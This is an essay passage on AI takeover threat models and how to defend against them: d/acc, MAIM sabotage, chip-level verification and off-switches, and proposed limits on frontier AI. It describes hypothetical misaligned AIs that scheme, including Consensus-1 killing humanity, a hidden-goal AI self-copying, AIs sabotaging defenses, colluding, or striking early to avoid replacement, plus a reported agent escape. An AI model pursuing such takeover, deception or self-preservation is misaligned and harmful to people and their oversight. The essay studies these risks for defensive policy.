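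Buterin has since applied this argument to the AI companies that consider themselves careful. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he opposes what the writer Scott Alexander calls "Plan C", in which the good companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Plan C is not Alexander's first choice, since he still supports a global pause. Buterin replies that Plan C amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys accelerate to get there first.

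Buterin also doubts that several companies could follow Plan C at once. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he expects each to see the others' decisions as dangerous, which would lead to an arms race. He would rather combine publicly available AI models with dispersed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds that he wants to split up models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), presumably so that no single party could run a model. He says he has only medium confidence in these views.

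### A setting that people can change

Buterin made his most direct case against a dominant guardian in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

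Buterin objects to a scenario in which the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though people cure cancer and aging by 2029. A world with that much technology could also clean its air and detect new pathogens. He estimates that measures already in development could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of ten or more, and he expects the world's second-strongest AI to be able to install the equipment.

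He concludes that the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else is not fixed in advance. He compares it to a knob that people can turn toward safety by spreading defensive technology, or toward danger by helping one company get far ahead. On this view, a race to build one dominant, aligned AI creates much of the vulnerability that the AI is supposed to protect against. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be able to resist it.

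### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin argues that defenses can work even if they can't fully stop an attack, because a high probability that the attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. He still thinks a full biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous, whatever people did.

Defenses could deter an AI even if they would probably fail against an attack. Suppose the AI values total victory at 1, defeat at 0, and its present position at 0.8. It expects to gain from attacking only if its chance of victory is above 80 percent, so defenses that lowered this chance from 99 to 70 percent would be enough to deter it.

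The result depends on how much the AI has to lose. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that a model expecting replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. For such a model, the present position might be worth only 1 percent as much as victory, so a 2 percent chance of winning would be enough. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible might also place little value on a comfortable role in human society. Deterrence is useless against the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who accept their own destruction, so defenses against them have to stop the attack or limit the damage.

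The calculation also assumes that an AI whose first strike fails has lost. Kokotajlo (2025) disputes this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He accepts that hardened defenses might prevent a sudden, total victory, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still face an enormous army of robots built in the United States and China. If the AI had a 30 percent chance of winning at once, and otherwise an 80 percent chance of winning the war, its overall chance would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86 percent, which is high enough for it to attack in the example above.

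So deterrence of this kind requires survivors who can fight back or shut the AI down. Air filters and secure software could keep people alive and their computers running, but they would not give survivors that ability.

### Armoring the sheep

Buterin wants defenses that make people and their infrastructure harder to harm, whoever attacks. He wants to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", which would mean finding every attacker and stopping them in time, as in Bostrom's Panopticon.

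He has two objections to relying on the hunt. Without a dominant power, several governments would have to hunt, and each would see the others' surveillance and strike forces as a threat. A powerful AI could also take over a top-down defense and use it to attack. A worldwide network of cameras and armed drones would give whoever captured it most of what a tyrant needs. Air filters are less dangerous in this respect because a hacker could do little more than switch them off.

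Other armor could be used to harm its wearers. Buterin suggests that people in the world of *AI 2027* might wear devices that print medicines and inject them automatically when they detect an infection. An attacker who took control of those devices could poison everyone wearing one. The danger of a captured device depends on what it can do to people, so even purely protective equipment would need limits on its powers.

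Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is feasible, but he doubts that it always is. His example is murder, which societies deal with by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armor would be impractical. This is a fair point about ordinary crime, but police catch most murderers only after they have killed, which is enough only because a society can survive individual murders. Hunting people who had a weapon that could kill everyone would require the near-perfect preventive policing that Bostrom describes. Kokotajlo would decide case by case, and he thinks armor would not be enough against superintelligent AI. In his view, the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, even if weaker ones are not.

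### Three preconditions

Buterin says his countermeasures against Consensus-1 would work for more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control the information environment so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

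He thinks control could end up local or centralized. Some police forces today are under strong national command and others are local, and AI may force all of them to change quickly. Governments might then all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or choose open-source systems developed nearby. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden doubted that American police AIs could compete with the national military's AI. He suggested that military units could instead run AIs from different companies, but worried that all the AIs might be misaligned and cooperate against humanity.

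Buterin is more confident about defending against hacking because he expects mature computer security to strongly favor defenders. He thinks many people give up too early on secure computers and resistance to persuasion.

### Defense against mass persuasion

An AI could defeat good defenses by convincing people that they don't need any, or that anyone building them is a criminal. To protect against this, Buterin suggests a more fragmented internet, which would make it harder for one persuader to dominate what everyone hears. He also suggests personal AIs that run on people's own devices, are loyal to them, and warn them about manipulation. He mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, as an early version. With a personal AI, someone facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an analyzer almost as capable as the persuader.

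A personal AI should be able to protect its user from manipulation if recognizing manipulation is somewhat easier than producing it. It could notice that an argument relied on a false figure, or that a message was designed to frighten its reader, without being able to write anything as persuasive itself. But a small program on a phone might be far less capable than the persuader, and nobody knows how large a difference in capability it could overcome.

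Buterin admits that it would be very difficult to get such tools to everyone in the few years that *AI 2027* allows, but says it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the most important decisions. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

Kokotajlo replies that in the scenario's worse ending, nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only AIs close in ability to the leading American ones belong to a Chinese company, which has raced just as hard and also has misaligned systems. American leaders would not trust the company's analyzer, and he thinks they would be right. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought it might matter more whether people could learn to test an AI for alignment. The misaligned AIs would have to stop people from discovering such a test, which could be hard if they were only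 somewhat superhuman.

Consulting several AIs helps only if they do not all make the same mistakes. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) criticizes a vision of AI in which huge data centers all run copies of the same thing. But having many companies might not produce enough variety. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading developers would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

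### When one gap is enough

Safety engineers often stack several imperfect safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss. This is called the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that raised the concern about defensive AIs having to obey the law describes a hypothetical logistics AI that passes its alignment tests but has a hidden goal of controlling its network. When it starts copying itself onto other machines, security software detects the unusual traffic, and people isolate the AI before it can do much harm.

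The essay also describes a "single domain theorem", under which such a defense fails if attackers can win in just one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. For example, excellent computer security would not help against a pathogen deadly enough to end organized resistance.

Suppose an AI can try to take over by hacking, disease or persuasion, and success at any one is enough. The attempts are independent, with a 1 percent chance of success for hacking, 1 percent for disease and 50 percent for persuasion. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.50), or about 51 percent. Perfect defenses against hacking and disease would lower this only to 50 percent, while halving the chance of successful persuasion would lower it to about 26 percent. Defenders therefore reduce the risk most by working on their weakest domain, which may not be the one they understand best.

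The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is an open question whether success in any single domain is enough. If the AI had to succeed at hacking, disease and persuasion together, its chance in the same example would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.50, or 0.005 percent. The takeover in *AI 2027* falls between these two cases, since Consensus-1 first has to win people's trust and, after the disease, still needs drones to kill the survivors.

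But defenses in different domains may depend on one another. Buterin's own preconditions imply that protection against disease would fail if an AI could disable the equipment by hacking or persuade people not to install it. An AI that succeeded in one domain could then succeed more easily in others, so the chances in these examples would no longer be independent.

There may also be attacks that nobody has thought of. Demski argued that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better way to kill people than any specific plan humans can imagine, so defeating the plan in *AI 2027* shows little. Even in that scenario, Buterin names two threats that his biological defenses would not cover, mosquito-sized drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). He thinks neither would allow a sudden clean victory. The best protection against unknown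 attacks may be the infrastructure he calls underrated, because a town that can produce its own food and power is better off after almost any disaster.

### Who builds the defenses, and when

Demski also pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, and people would depend on those same AIs to develop defensive technology. The AIs could fail to develop the defenses that would stop them, or develop poor versions. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, people would have reason to suspect the AI.

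Kokotajlo thought an AI could avoid this trap by supporting many impressive projects and neglecting only the ones that threatened its plans. He expected that some people would be suspicious but could not persuade enough others that the AI was malicious. He conceded that this would change if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses built. This is a reason to start work on defenses while people can still develop and test them without relying on an AI they cannot check.

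The record so far is not encouraging. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of psychosis before chatbots began causing it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described a similar problem in biological defense. He said that vaccine programs had stalled after their success against Covid and that he saw little real effort to install air filters everywhere. He thought many of the neglected measures needed no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money.

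Protective technology is neglected partly because it often benefits people who have not paid for it. In *d/acc*, Buterin notes that avoiding central points of control also rules out many ordinary business models, and he proposes new ways of funding public goods. Without such funding, rich places would probably get protection first. Uneven protection might still deter an AI that feared retaliation from the survivors, but an attack could kill everyone who was unprotected.

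### Buying time

Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay to be that there might not be time to build all these defenses. If AI as capable as people is three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up the good technologies is not enough, and someone must also slow down the dangerous ones. In *d/acc* he offers two proposals.

The milder one is legal liability for the users, operators and developers of AI. He would also consider making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give owners everywhere a reason to improve their security.

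If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies all provide a signature every week. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. Buterin considers militaries a likely source of catastrophe. Any one of the three bodies could stop the machines by withholding its signature, so an attacker who captured one could cause great disruption. The attacker could not use the system to run a secret AI project, however, because the machines would still need signatures from the other two.

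Buterin calls both measures temporary, because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. Even so, the pause involves enforcement, because someone would have to inspect the hardware and act against governments that built chips without the lock. So if powerful AI is only a few years away, even Buterin, the leading advocate of dispersed defense, would not rely on it alone. Kokotajlo is closer to Buterin than their argument suggests. He also rejects the idea that one dominant AI is the only path, and he wants countries to jointly govern the development of advanced AI, in an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council. He thinks this could work even if attack generally beats defense.

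## The case for limited enforcement shared among several powers

Advocates of shared enforcement agree with Bostrom that most people and governments must not have certain technologies, but they think several powers could withhold those technologies while also stopping one another from taking over. In an emergency, Buterin would want AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies keep authorizing them. Advocates of shared enforcement would set up arrangements like this from the start.

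The best-known plan of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. They would use threats to restrain states, which have a great deal to lose. Terrorists may not care what they lose, so the plan is to prevent them from getting dangerous AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

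During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that starting a nuclear war would probably lead to its own destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe AI is putting the great powers in a similar position. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

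Suppose the US government gathers top researchers and a huge number of AI chips at a desert site to build a superintelligence. China can see the site by satellite. If the Americans lose control of the AI, it could kill people in both countries. If they keep control, they could use it to force China to obey. China therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the Americans to stay in control. The US government can foresee this, so it should not begin a project that it expects China to stop. The same reasoning should deter China from starting its own project.

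A rival could interfere in several ways, which the plan arranges as a ladder from the mildest to the most dangerous:

- Spies read the developers' messages and break into their devices.
- Hackers or disloyal staff secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished AI is disappointing.
- Hackers openly attack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
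- Missiles destroy the data center or its power supply.
- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

These attacks are hard to prevent. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

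MAIM therefore depends on data centers being easier to attack than to defend, and its advocates want to keep them that way. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other, and they suggest similar understandings against fortifying data centers. Buterin, however, expects mature computer security to strongly favor defenders. If he is right, hackers will eventually be unable to sabotage a rival's training run, and missiles may be the only option left.

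A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is believable only if carrying it out would be worthwhile. Suppose a state counts its own ruin as a loss of 100 and thinks there is a probability *p* that the project will ruin it. If sabotage would bring a loss of *E*, including from any retaliation, it is worthwhile when 100*p* > *E*. If secret hacking would bring a loss of 1, the state should hack any project with more than a 1 percent chance of ruining it. If a missile strike would bring a loss of 40 because it might start a war, the chance has to be above 40 percent. If sabotage brings only a small loss, the threat is believable early on, when nobody can be sure what a project will achieve. But states then also have a reason to attack projects that have a 98 percent chance of doing them no harm.

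Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to avoid needless attacks by making the escalation ladder clear in advance, building large data centers far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them. AI inspectors could report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets to foreign officials. States could also install jointly controlled off-switches. Hendrycks and his coauthors do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope that fear of sabotage will push states to agree on better ways of checking one another.

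### Whether a rival could see a bid and stop it

Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that a state could recognize a bid for dominance in time, or stop one without starting a war.

Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show what its owners are training there. Computing power is also becoming a poorer guide to how capable an AI will be. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that some training techniques yield more capability than others from the same computing power. The clearest example is reasoning training, which comes after a model's initial training and teaches it to work through problems at length. A better technique might give one side a large lead without any new buildings for satellites to photograph. States have also hidden programs that were much easier to recognize. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran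 a secret program with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned the program's true scale only from defectors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on espionage to find out what satellite images don't show. At most AI companies, an intruder would need only one previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, to get in. Espionage is a good solution as long as people do the research and discuss it at work. It becomes less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because there are fewer employees to spy on and less time between a breakthrough and its use.

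It is also hard to tell when a bid for dominance has begun. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company that releases a better model every few months never reaches an obvious point at which its rivals must act. As evidence that governments think about preventive attacks, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government that hesitated in the same way over AI could wait too long.

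Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which helps saboteurs avoid detection, but a government that blames a disappointing model on bad luck will probably just try again. If the saboteurs reveal their methods to frighten the government, its engineers can fix the vulnerabilities they exploited. Nuclear powers don't have this problem because they can display their missiles without making them less destructive.

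If hacking fails, the remaining steps are acts of war between countries with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that missile strikes are probably unnecessary and that an escalation ladder known to both sides makes misunderstandings less likely. They also think the alternatives are worse. A voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and an open race for dominance would provoke the same attacks with no agreed limits. This is a good reason to expect sabotage whatever anyone recommends, but a weaker reason to expect stability, because an unavoidable standoff can still be likely to break down.

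### Keeping chips and models from terrorists

Threats of sabotage would not deter the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". To stop them, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures like those that keep enriched uranium away from terrorists because, it argues, attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure.

Anyone selling advanced AI chips would need a license that named the buyer, and buyers would have to report any resale. Inspectors would visit data centers and check the chips there against official records. Between visits, cameras that reveal any tampering would show whether the chips were still in place. Officials would also confirm that chips their owners declared obsolete had been destroyed and not secretly sold.

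The chips themselves could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a new authorization, or to connect only to chips in an approved group, which would make it harder to assemble a secret supercomputer. They could also show roughly where they are, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip replies to a trusted server at a known location within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than 150 kilometers away, since the signal had to travel there and back. Network delays make the method less precise, but it can usually establish which country a chip is in.

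Models are harder to contain, because someone who steals a model's weights can copy them endlessly. The plan aims to keep weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who believe that everyone should have them, but not from a superpower's spies. According to the plan, keeping those spies out would take years and drive away many of the best researchers, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of this group in most American AI companies. Complete secrecy could also convince rivals that a bid for dominance was under way. The plan treats public release, which nobody can reverse, as a greater concern and calls for an international ban on releasing the weights of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist.

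The ban works only if every country able to train such an AI takes part, and more countries will be able to as training becomes cheaper. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the current frontier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They hope it will give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, two measures that advocates of dispersed defense also want.

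Rivals have worked together in this way before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. But this precedent is weaker evidence about whether rivals would limit their own most powerful weapons.

### Hardware that rivals could both trust

A state that accepts limits on its AI needs to know that its rivals are keeping to them too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how AI chips could provide the evidence. Each chip would come with a "guarantee processor" sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the AI chip had done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. For example, it might confirm that a training run had stayed below a certain size, without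 revealing anything else about the model.

Whoever designs the guarantee processor might leave a secret way around it. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Rival states could reduce this risk by designing the processor together and making each side justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed. Other countries could then trust the device as long as they believed the two sides weren't colluding. Duplicating the parts might raise the cost of security from 5 percent of a chip's cost to 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie consider affordable.

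Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. If a cheat slips *n* altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors examine at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*. The chance is 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices and over 99 percent for 5,000, but only 0.1 percent for a single device. Random checks therefore protect well against secretly training a powerful AI, which takes many chips, but are almost useless against the theft of an existing model, for which one altered device may be enough. Preventing theft would depend on other measures, such as guarding the data centers and shipping chips in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

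Aarne and Petrie also discuss "balance of power guarantees", which would use the hardware to keep AI from upsetting the balance between states. For instance, two rivals might set their chips to stop if either side used more than an agreed amount of computing power for training. Each could then hold back without fearing that the other was secretly pulling ahead. Such guarantees have to be weighed against "sovereignty guarantees", which protect a state from interference in its own affairs. A government might welcome limits on its rival's chips but be unwilling to let foreigners help decide what its own can do.

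The hardware could support two kinds of agreement. In one, chips supply evidence, and governments decide how to respond to violations. In the other, the chips enforce a set of rules automatically, and several parties must approve any update to the rules. If they cannot agree, the chips fall back on a basic set of rules that also serves as a bill of rights. Automatic enforcement would be faster, but a mistake in the rules could affect every chip at once.

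### Many hands on the switch

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would combine MAIM with an international organization. It starts from the objection that states would keep competing even if their AI were equally capable. A country could get ahead by automating its factories and army faster than its rivals, and it could later turn civilian robots into weapons. Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites, which makes training harder to monitor.

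The proposal would therefore put most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities, where an international organization would coordinate development. The organization could stop dangerous work by cutting off access. Each member state would also have ways to monitor and stop dangerous AI, such as off-switches that several members control together. In extreme cases, a member could attack on its own. If someone captured the organization, the members could shut down its facilities.

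If many states can each halt a project, at least one will very likely act against a dangerous one. Suppose ten states decide independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of failing to act when it should. All ten would fail only about six times in a million. But if each state also had a 2 percent chance per year of halting harmless work, whether by mistake or to win concessions, at least one would do so in about 18 percent of years.

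Requiring any three of the ten to agree would largely solve this problem. False halts would occur in about 0.09 percent of years, and the group would fail to halt a dangerous project about 0.16 percent of the time. But real governments would not decide independently. Allies share intelligence and interests, so a powerful state might persuade most of the others to ignore its own project.

It is harder to see how such a system would begin. Under the proposal, France, the United Kingdom, the European Union or other willing states could form a coalition open to everyone and announce in advance what kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene. But the United States and China have the most advanced AI, and they would have to place much of it under shared control. Threats from weaker states might persuade them to do so, or might cause the kind of crisis the proposal is supposed to prevent.

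### Between anarchy and hierarchy

Political scientists usually distinguish between anarchy, in which states have no authority above them, and hierarchy, in which someone rules. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney describes a third form of order, "negarchy", whose members create institutions that restrain all of them, so that they neither fight one another nor fall under a single ruler. Deudney thinks people need such institutions wherever they can easily do one another great harm, and that nuclear weapons have extended this need to the whole world.

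His main example is the United States between the Constitution of 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their own militias. Military power was also divided within the federal government, where Congress could raise an army and declare war while the president commanded the troops. States could look to the union for protection from their neighbors and still had some means to resist the union itself.

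By this standard, MAIM alone is still a form of anarchy, because states restrain each other only by threatening attack. Joint off-switches and processors from both sides would bring it closer to Deudney's third form, since each state would give up some freedom in return for a lasting check on the others. Mutual restraint can also fail. In the American example, the states eventually fought a civil war over slavery and secession, which left the federal government much stronger.

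### Agreed limits on AI

Governments and AI companies have recently moved toward shared limits, but not yet toward shared enforcement. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

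The United States and China agreed the same month to hold talks on what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump uses the term for AI in general. Both governments said they would also set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Such a channel might keep a state from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country can build.

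On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would apply the limits even to a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding. That would rule out a dominant AI guardian while the limits held.

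Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the statement's title, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI has a clear reason to want shared rules. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result.

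OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, as Pachocki (2026) had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that come next, its perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A limit would forbid companies from going below a set perplexity until they had the required safeguards.

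Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after its initial training and does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for success. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable.

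Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that among reasoning models with publicly available weights, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52 percent of the pace of the best such models. If that also held for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models. A useful agreement would probably need several measures, and inspectors who could examine how companies train their models.

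Anthropic would rather start with legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how soon a company could use a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

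### Whether the coalition would be a singleton

States that deter one another through sabotage are not a singleton, because no decision-maker stands above them and they can still fight. An organization that held most of the world's advanced computing power would be much closer to being one, even if its members voted on its decisions, since a singleton can be democratic. To avoid becoming a singleton, it would have to leave its members able to quit or shut it down.

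For countries outside the coalition, shared enforcement might not differ much from enforcement by a single ruler. If the United States and China agreed on every question about AI, a third country would be as powerless to build a forbidden system as it would be under one ruler. The coalition might leave that country's taxes, courts and borders alone, but a single ruler could do that too.

A coalition could also turn into a singleton without anyone planning it. A member's off-switch is useful only if the member can tell when to use it. If every government came to rely on the organization's own AI to judge which projects were dangerous, they would still have their switches but no independent basis for using them. Unequal growth could have a similar effect. If American export controls left China far behind, China could no longer restrain the United States, and the agreement would last only as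 long as the American government wanted it to.

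## Whether growing technology favors attackers or defenders in general

AI will probably help both attackers and defenders. Hackers will find more software flaws, and so will the engineers who fix them. How much power a guardian needs depends partly on which side gains more, which a few theorists have tried to work out for conflict in general.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe begin with two neighboring countries that each double their armies. This should make no difference under Lynn-Jones's definition of the balance, because only the ratio of the two budgets matters. But a country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because invaders will go around the wall. With twice the money, it can wall off the whole border. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans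 took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both sides had spent twice as much, the defense might have done noticeably better.

To capture such effects, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a formula that relates the expected outcome of a conflict to what each side puts into it. They write it as *F*(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. Success might mean the area of land captured or the number of computers broken into, and investment might mean dollars or tanks. They derive two measures of the balance from this function:

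- The **ratio-for-success** is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher number means an easier attack, which is the reverse of Lynn-Jones's ratio.
- **Success-from-a-ratio** fixes the ratio between the two budgets and asks how well the attacker does. If the defender spends *R* times as much as the attacker, it equals *F*(*D*/*R*, *D*).

If both measures rise as *D* grows, more investment by both sides helps the attacker, and if they fall, it helps the defender. In OD-scaling ("offensive-then-defensive scaling"), they first rise and then fall.

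### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect offensive-then-defensive scaling (OD-scaling) in ground invasions. In their model, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. Defenders have the advantage in an even fight, so the attacker needs a larger force wherever it tries to break through. Only so many troops can usefully fight in one place.

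Suppose there are ten points, each with room for one attacking division. The defender spreads its forces evenly across them, and the attacker needs a 2:1 advantage. If each side has one division, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets 0.1 of a division, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has three divisions, the attacker strikes at three points and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five, every attacking division meets half a division, which is just enough to stop it.

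At low force levels, the attacker benefits from concentrating where the defense is thin, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. At high levels, the defender achieves defensive saturation, covering every point so well that no gaps remain. The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 relied on gaps. A disinformation campaign made the Germans guard many possible landing sites, and the Allies still struggled at the beaches they chose. If both sides had had far more troops, the Germans could have defended all the likely sites more comfortably, but the Allies might have had trouble landing theirs, because they were already running out of room on one beach.

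Software flaws follow the same pattern in a second model. An attacker wants "zero days", which are flaws the defender has not yet discovered. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker accumulates zero days. If they both search thoroughly, the defender has already found and fixed almost everything the attacker finds.

### A program with a hundred flaws

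A simplified example shows how far the search may have to go before defenders are safe. A program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *x*. The defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is *x*(1 − *x*), so the attacker has 100·*x*(1 − *x*) usable flaws on average.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
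|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | about 10% |

The average number of usable flaws peaks when the attacker and defender each find half of all flaws. But if the attacker needs only one usable flaw, the defender gains almost nothing until both sides find well over 90 percent of all flaws. When both find 99 percent, the attacker still succeeds 63 percent of the time.

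Defenders can do better by designing systems so that one flaw isn't enough. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days in Windows. At 99 percent, an attack on the imaginary program that needed any four usable flaws would have only about a 2 percent chance of success.

The effort an attacker needs, relative to the defender's, also changes as the defender fixes more flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds one on average. If the defender spends 50 units and fixes half the flaws, an attacker can expect to find one of the rest with only 2 units, a twenty-fifth of the defender's effort. If the defender spends 99 units and fixes 99 flaws, the attacker has to spend 100 units to expect to find the one that remains. A guardian's resources might therefore look hopelessly inadequate for years and become sufficient once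 it had found nearly all the flaws.

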